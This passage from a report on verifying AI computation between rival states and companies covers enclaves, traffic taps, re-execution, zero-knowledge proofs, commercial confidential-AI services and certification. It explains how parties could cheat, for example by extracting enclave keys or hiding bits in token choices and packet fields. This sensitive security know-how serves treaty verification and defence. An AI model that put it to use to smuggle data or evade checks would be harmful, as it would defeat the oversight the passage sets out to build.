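None of this stops A from cutting B off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, predicts that many states will reject technology that lets another country disable their chips remotely, because it would give that country too much leverage. A can cut off B's access to the model without touching the chips, by having its key server withhold the key the next time the enclave restarts. If B relies on the model in a crisis, it could ask A to leave a copy of the key with a third ally, which would release it only to the approved enclave.

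### Competitors

When A and B are companies, neither has to host the other's secrets. They can rent a machine from a cloud company that has no stake in aircraft counts and would lose customers if it tampered with the machine. Any firm could afford the $1,000 device that extracts an enclave's signing key, but B would have to get it into a guarded building, probably by bribing a technician. If this were discovered, B would face prosecution and a lawsuit from A.

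Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced private groups and states. He expects the firms to attack mostly through software, for example by modifying firmware that the start-up checks don't protect well. Existing defenses such as signed firmware can in principle stop this. Private groups might also measure a chip's power use to work out its keys, or disturb its voltage to make a security check fail. Ansari is writing about companies that want to evade license fees or reporting rules, but a company seeking a rival's data would have much the same options.

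B's easiest attack is distillation, which an enclave doesn't prevent. A therefore needs a limit on the number of queries and a contract that forbids copying.

Gloria Z points out that companies selling private AI services have a financial reason to fix many of the problems other enclave users care about. But they gain little by defending against an intelligence service, and routine can make them careless about simpler things. Her examples include neglected updates, ignored key revocations and checks that somebody has replaced with empty ones. A and B should therefore test whether their system rejects a bad report, such as one from a chip with outdated firmware. If a government is helping B, A should plan for the attacks in the last column of the table.

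### Why rival states can't share a chip

C can't rely on an enclave in A's machine, and A wouldn't put its weights in a machine from C. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make one. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It assumes the hardest case, in which each government works with all of its country's companies, so neither side can trust the other's chip makers.

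Inspecting the chips doesn't rule out a backdoor. Cankaya cites researchers who created one by changing only the impurities in a chip's silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is unlikely to be visible even under an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

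Cankaya's alternative limits the shared parts to components that contain no logic. The main one is a fiber splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that light in one also enters the other. Both sides can examine it under a microscope. For everything else, each side uses its own computers and compares the results with the other's.

### Recording everything and re-running samples

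With A as the party under inspection, the system would work roughly like this:

1. A puts its AI servers in a closed area that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A splitter on each cable copies the traffic to a simple device that C trusts, called a tap. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and sends C only the hashes.
3. Another splitter shows A everything that the tap sends, and A recalculates the hashes to check that they contain nothing else. The hashes also pass through a relay that A controls, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light signal. C's tap checks that the relay hasn't changed them.
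4. A stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part contains.
5. Later, C picks some of the hashes. A delivers the matching traffic, the weights and the software settings to a disconnected room inside its own facility.
6. The room holds at least three sets of computers: one that A trusts, one that C trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the traffic against the hashes and re-runs the computation.
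7. A short verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

C could ask about the record that contains the bomber count. The three sets of computers would run the declared model on the same photograph, and C would learn only whether they produced the same number.

The computers that C trusts would handle A's weights and photograph in readable form, so A has to tightly control what leaves the room. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. One of C's computers could leak a bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, because this would prevent a verdict and C would notice. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

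The computers that each side trusts must be simple, which makes them too slow to run a large model. They would therefore pass the work to ordinary GPUs and compare the results themselves. They wouldn't reveal the answer A had claimed, so a compromised GPU couldn't just repeat it. But that GPU could still produce the same false answer as A's original server if both contained the same backdoor, which is one reason to use chips from different suppliers.

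To monitor a whole data center, C would check records chosen at random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks is the same for a million records as for a billion. But 0.1% can be a lot of records. In the paper's example, a data center fleet with 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those is 17 million.

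Cankaya expects the risk of detection to deter a state from cheating in secret, because a single mistake would expose the cheating. This deterrent depends on what happens after a failed check. A random hardware error can look like cheating, and a state that cheated can blame a hardware error. The two governments would need an agreed procedure for distinguishing errors from cheating, which Cankaya does not specify.

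The draft would replace the disconnected room with zero-knowledge proofs if they come to require little enough computation. It estimates that 100 GPUs making proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day from a model with 13 billion weights, enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests involved cheating. The estimate uses zkLLM's speed from 2024, and newer systems are many times faster. A proof is already the better choice for one bomber count, because A can make it without letting any of C's equipment into the building. Re-running samples is more useful for broader questions, such as whether A's servers also ran models that A never declared.

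Nobody has built the complete system, but parts of it are in everyday use. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their version of the tap in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect purpose-built hardware to keep up, but haven't tested any. The system also can't detect a data center that A has kept secret.

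### When the second run gives a different result

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly because of floating-point rounding. This should rarely matter for the bomber count, since a tiny rounding difference changes a whole number only when the model is very close to counting one more aircraft.

It matters more for text. The simplest solution is to accept small differences, but then A could send hidden messages by choosing between two words that would both pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would hide about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, A could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which A controls every answer and the GPUs run constantly, but it is far more than A could send by other hidden routes, such as faking hardware failures,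 which would carry about a kilobit a day.

Cankaya's solution is to record whatever affects the rounding: the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how A divides the work among GPUs, and the *batch size* (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so A would have to log one extra whole number per step. The computers in the room can then repeat the calculation on the same kind of GPU, or imitate its rounding in software on a different one. Cankaya has demonstrated the imitation on Qwen3-4B, with a program that isn't yet optimized for speed. DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

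Hidden messages could also travel in the technical fields attached to each data packet, because some of these fields can hold almost any number. Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite them with random numbers that neither side controls. A and C each commit to a number, then reveal both numbers and combine them. If at least one of them chose at random, the result is random.

### Power, radio and memory

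The taps are useless if A can get information past them, for example by making a server emit faint radio signals. Cankaya would have C install radio and sound sensors that transmit only an alarm, and would add jammers and filters on the power lines. The aim is to keep hidden communication below about a kilobit per second, because stopping it completely is much harder. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but sending the number of bombers would take a fraction of a second.

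Electricity meters can show that a site is using far more computing power than it declared. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But the power reading alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false alarm rates. Programs that also analyze network traffic and chip activity have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them. A's aircraft counter might run on a single server, whose power use would hardly show on the building's meter.

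Inspectors could also check for hidden programs by filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at short notice. If A had kept some of the memory for another program, it would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere, and the delay could reveal the program. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. But nobody has shown that inspectors can use a probe on the network to distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

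According to Gloria Z, the value of such measurements comes from combining them, because a cheater would have to keep the power readings, network records and computation logs consistent with one another.

### Are enclaves good enough for a treaty?

Gloria Z argues for building treaty checks on enclaves. Companies already sell AI services that run in them, and an inspector could request the same signed reports that customers do. The approved program could log the computing power it used and apply the treaty's rules without revealing users' data. She accepts that today's enclaves are unacceptably vulnerable in a dispute between states, but considers most of the flaws fixable. She worries most about the chip maker's control of the keys, which she hopes open chip designs will eventually reduce.

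She also describes a gap that better chips wouldn't close. Each report covers one virtual machine, so the host can start another without the inspector knowing. If a data center with 10,000 GPUs used 1% of its capacity this way, and each GPU did 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden program would take 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

Cankaya rejects enclaves as the foundation of a treaty, because rivals are unlikely to believe that a chip maker could resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". This objection is strong when the chip maker is American and A is the United States. It is weaker if enclaves are only an additional check, because a forged report would still have to match the recorded traffic and the re-run samples, which don't depend on the chip maker's keys.

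Ansari would accept less than perfect security, as long as inspectors could find out afterwards if a state had attacked its own chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly, combining inspections, cameras and records of nuclear material. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that a flaw planted at the factory is a more serious danger.

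That argument works for a device that counts each chip's operations, because a cheater has to defeat the counter for every chip. It doesn't work for attestation unless the inspectors accept only keys from chips they have registered and watched, because a cheater could otherwise use a single stolen key to sign false reports for any number of machines. Tamper evidence also can't undo a leak of the model's weights.

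All three authors rely on physical security to some extent. Cankaya's design also needs guards and inspections, with seals as a useful extra layer. They disagree mainly over how much to trust the chips inside the guarded building. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, while the hardware that would be most useful for a treaty is the least developed. For example, chips that count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become common enough. Until then, inspectors could visit A's data centers, but C would need something like Cankaya's taps to know what the machines did between visits.

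## How ready are these methods for classified and other high-security use?

Nobody sells Cankaya's complete system of taps and re-runs, but A and B could rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU today. Whether they should trust it with secrets depends on four tests:

- **Size:** does the method run a model as large as the user needs, at a usable speed?
- **Routine use:** do people already depend on it every day, so that its developers have had to fix the common faults?
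- **Certification:** has an independent body tested it against a published standard?
- **A hostile state:** does it still protect the secret when a hostile state has the machine?

An enclave that protects phone users from a curious employee may still fail in C's laboratory, so each method needs a separate rating on each test.

### Commercial services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. In all three, the user's device checks the server's attestation before sending a request, as Gloria Z describes. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere began offering businesses a similar service, an encrypted version of its Model Vault.

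| Service | What the company promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple can't read requests | A log of the approved software, which the user's device consults |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google can't read requests | The published design and the server's attestation |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta can't read messages | A log that Cloudflare signs, the Trail of Bits audit, and the programs themselves for approved researchers |
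| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read prompts or answers | An attestation certificate with every answer |

A state would probably target one particular user, so designs like these often try to prevent anyone who controls request routing from sending a chosen user to a compromised server. B can't hide among many users in the same way. If it rents a whole machine to keep other customers' programs away, the cloud company's staff can tell which machine to attack.

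A most needs to hide its weights from whoever runs the machine. The phone services don't test this, because they hide users' requests from the company that runs the service. NVIDIA has announced a product for A's purpose, Confidential Bare Metal. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026), it should help developers of the most advanced models keep control of their models while running them on other companies' machines.

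Cohere's service is closer to what B needs. According to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*, the customer runs a small program called a proxy, which checks the attestation, encrypts each request and refuses to connect if the check fails. On machines with AMD processors, the proxy evaluates the evidence itself. On Intel machines, Intel's verification service does this, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*. The AMD version would suit B better because B's own computer makes the decision, although the check still relies on AMD's signing keys.

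The service handles only medium-sized models. Cohere's *Supported models* specifies a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory for every model. That memory holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, and fewer in practice because queries also use memory. A model that counts aircraft would fit. The service is still in beta and runs only in the United States.

Customers also can't yet read all the software they are trusting. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

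Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists several remaining risks: hardware side channels, attacks by someone with "deep physical access", observation of the timing and size of requests, and a host that switches the machine off. Cohere adds that it couldn't hand over prompts under a legal order because it has no readable copy. That would defeat an ordinary demand for records. But the machines are in Microsoft's cloud, and a government that could get into Microsoft's building could use the physical attacks that Cohere lists as a remaining risk.

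An agency that expects to keep a system for ten years or more also faces the risk that vendors will discontinue products it relies on. OPAQUE published its standard for releasing keys to model weights in September. By October it was winding down and its team was joining Anthropic, although the Confidential Computing Consortium reports that the standard will remain available through a project called AgenTrust. Intel has announced that its next server platform, Diamond Rapids, will be the last to support SGX, with security updates into the early 2030s.

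### What governments use

Governments already run commercial AI on classified networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude reached such networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the secure software platform, and Amazon, which ran the cloud.

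Amazon's cloud runs most of the classified models that US agencies use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are short of the newest chips, partly because they didn't set aside enough money for buildings to house them. The shortage also limits their use of enclaves, because without Blackwell or Rubin machines an agency can't have the encrypted links between GPUs or the larger protected memory that big models need.

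The Pentagon also plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified military data. In government plans, "secure enclave" may mean a guarded facility or a processor feature. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that outside confidential computing, an enclave can be a physically separate component with its own processor and memory.

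According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to have copies of companies' models trained on classified data in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes a secure data center cleared for classified projects.

Guards and clearances suit the Pentagon because it decides who enters the building. The companies face a different risk, because a copy of their weights goes into a facility they may not control. A processor enclave there could help protect those weights.

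A model trained on classified documents would also need guarding. Until now, the approved models could read such documents but not be trained on them. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights, and a user could then extract some of that text. The Pentagon intends to test the models on unclassified data first.

NATO has also chosen physical separation. In November 2025, its communications agency signed a contract with Google for an air-gapped cloud, which runs without a connection to the public internet.

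### What the certificates cover

Accreditation applies to a complete system in a particular place, so the official who grants it considers the guards, staff, cables and software as well as the certificates for individual products.

FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for the parts of a product that encrypt or sign data and generate keys. Level 1, the lowest of its four levels, requires sound cryptography but little physical protection. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence. Levels 3 and 4 require hardware that resists tampering or responds to it, for example by erasing its keys. For classified data, a US agency generally also needs NSA-approved encryption.

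NVIDIA's H100 has a Level 2 FIPS certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the firm that helped NVIDIA get it. AMD's "Genoa" server processors have a Level 1 certificate (NIST's *Certificate #4941*).

The evaluations cover less than a buyer might assume. AMD's (2025) security policy for the newer "Turin" processor gives a rating of Level 1, both overall and for physical security. The evaluated parts are mainly a small internal processor, a random number generator, a cryptographic coprocessor and some permanent settings. The circuits that encrypt main memory aren't on AMD's list, and the policy's section on side channels is marked as not applicable. The TEE.fail researchers took signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a chip of this generation. Their result doesn't contradict the certificate, because the evaluation didn't cover that kind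 of attack.

Certification also lags behind the hardware. NVIDIA's newest rack, which has enough memory for a six-terabyte model, uses the company's Vera processors. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a cryptographic module for Vera entered review only on 16 September 2026. An agency that wants to run the largest models in a single protected area therefore can't yet require certified cryptography throughout.

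NIST's *IUT List* for 28 November 2026 includes 225 modules that laboratories are preparing or testing. Some are networking and storage parts of Amazon's Nitro system, but no module's name suggests a zero-knowledge proof, homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation. FIPS 140-3 isn't well suited to products that use these newer methods, because its testing covers approved algorithms and the standards for these methods are still being developed.

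Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a set of requirements called a protection profile. Some simpler trusted execution environments are certified, but they can't prove to a remote party what software they are running. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that no profile covered this ability, and that none of the enclave platforms from Intel, AMD and Arm had been through an evaluation.

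NIAP, the American certification body, published version 2.0 of its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* in April 2026. A profile only sets requirements, so a chip maker would still have to submit a product for testing.

### Moving a model between classification levels

Agencies normally keep networks of different classification levels separate. To move data between them, they use a cross-domain solution, which is an approved device that checks each message, or have a trained person review the data.

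A would presumably give its weights the same classification as the images. It could send the weights over an ordinary network if it used approved encryption. Decrypting them in an enclave on a network with a lower classification would be much harder to justify, because an official would have to accept the enclave as the only barrier between the two classification levels.

The answers also have to cross the boundary. A device can easily reject any message that isn't one of 20 aircraft types and a number below 100, but it can't check free text as reliably. A model that only counts aircraft would therefore be easier to approve than a chatbot trained on the same images.

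### What security agencies advise

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers enclaves "not secure enough" to stop targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who distrust a cloud company to stay off its shared machines and use enclaves as an extra layer of protection on dedicated hardware. It still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where a cloud company offers them, because they make some attacks harder.

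ANSSI also found that customers of the cloud services then available couldn't verify all the software that starts a confidential virtual machine. Cloud companies often supplied the first piece of firmware without letting customers review it, and in some services the component that stores later measurements ran outside the protected area. Customers with their own hardware can fix both problems, but they need expert engineers.

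Storing the keys is another difficulty. A customer who lets the cloud company manage them has to trust that company anyway. If A runs its own key server, a failure of the server, the cloud or the connection between them can stop the whole service.

ANSSI's advice to use open protocols such as RA-TLS for tying attestation to a connection is already out of date, because researchers have since published diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS.

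*Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more favorable. It finds no technical reason to avoid enclaves and recommends them for security-critical applications where possible and affordable. It describes many side-channel attacks as theoretical and argues that a cloud company and a chip maker would find it extremely hard to conspire, let alone keep the conspiracy secret.

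The Swiss agency published this version in May 2025, before the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, which required no help from a chip maker. The Swiss brief also compares an enclave only with an ordinary cloud server, and the enclave is better. ANSSI considers whether an enclave would stop a determined attacker who runs the server. A and B face that kind of attacker, so ANSSI's advice suits them better.

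Germany's data protection authorities are cautious too. DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025) criticizes the general claim that the technology keeps data secret from the cloud company. It notes that vendors use the term for anything from encrypted memory to simple access restrictions.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to available products, repeats a company's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", although neither Intel nor AMD promises this.

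### How each method rates

The sizes and speeds in the table are for language models, except in the row on training proofs.

| Method | Works at the needed size | Routine use | Certification | Holds against a state that has the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves | Yes for most models. One server runs a trillion weights, and larger models need NVIDIA's newest rack | Yes, in phone and business services | Partial. Some chips have FIPS 140-3 certificates for their cryptographic parts. ANSSI knew of no Common Criteria evaluation in 2025 | No. Equipment costing under $1,000 can extract signing keys |
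| Inference proofs | For selected answers. FlashProve handles 400 billion weights but takes about 72 times the GPU time | No, only prototypes and early products | No product in NIST's queue | Yes for correctness, but whoever makes the proof can read the query |
| Training proofs | Only for small models, such as image classifiers with 10 million weights | No | No product in NIST's queue | Yes for the computation, but not for where the data came from |
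| Homomorphic encryption | For small models. Bel-0 runs eight billion weights at two tokens per second, with short prompts | No, only demonstrations | No product in NIST's queue | Yes for the secrecy of the query, but B can't detect a false answer |
| Multi-party computation | For small models. The largest has 13 billion weights and takes more than 20 seconds per token | No, only research systems | No product in NIST's queue | Yes for secrecy, if the state doesn't control enough servers to combine the shares |
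| Re-execution | Probably, since it repeats ordinary inference, but nobody has tested the taps at full speed | No, although stock exchanges use similar taps | Nobody has built a complete system to certify | Its designers intend it to, but nobody has tested this |

Enclaves are less mature for checking training than for inference. As of August 2025, RAND warned against using AICert, a tool for verifiable training, in production.

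Some of these ratings are too harsh for A's aircraft-counting model, which could be far smaller than a modern language model. Inference proofs and sampled training proofs might both be practical for it, but homomorphic encryption is still poorly suited to whole satellite photographs.

### Combinations that are feasible now

A and B could start with their own server in a building that both agencies guard. Dedicated hardware follows ANSSI's advice and lets them inspect the start-up software, which cloud companies often do not disclose. The parts are already on sale. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Cisco has published a reference design that combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100s and a separate system for attestation and keys. The agencies would still have to record the identities of the chips, approve the program and restrict its answers.

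They could then add proofs for a sample of the answers. B would choose some at random, plus any it was about to act on. At FlashProve's ratio of 72 to 1, proving one answer in a hundred would add about 72% to the GPU time, and proving one in a thousand would add about 7%. The ratio may be quite different for an image model. A would also have to use a whole-number version of the model from the start.

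The proofs don't depend on the chip maker's keys, so they could expose a host that had forged its attestation reports and was running a different model. The program that makes the proofs would have to run inside the enclave, or at least inside the guarded building, because it has to read B's photographs.

Re-running a sample of queries takes much less computation than proving it. The agencies could repeat the sample on a second server in the same building, with a processor from a different manufacturer. Each check would take about as much computation as the original query. However, A's weights would be on two machines instead of one, and the check would miss a flaw in any part the machines share, such as NVIDIA's GPUs.

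C can use a proof without sharing a building with anyone, if A commits to its model in advance and agrees to prove any count that C disputes. Since no proof system has a certificate, C's own experts would have to study the design. They should also write their own checking program instead of running A's.

If B has a photograph that A must never see, the jointly guarded building may not be secure enough, because some of the guards would work for A. B would then have to host the enclave itself, if A allowed it.
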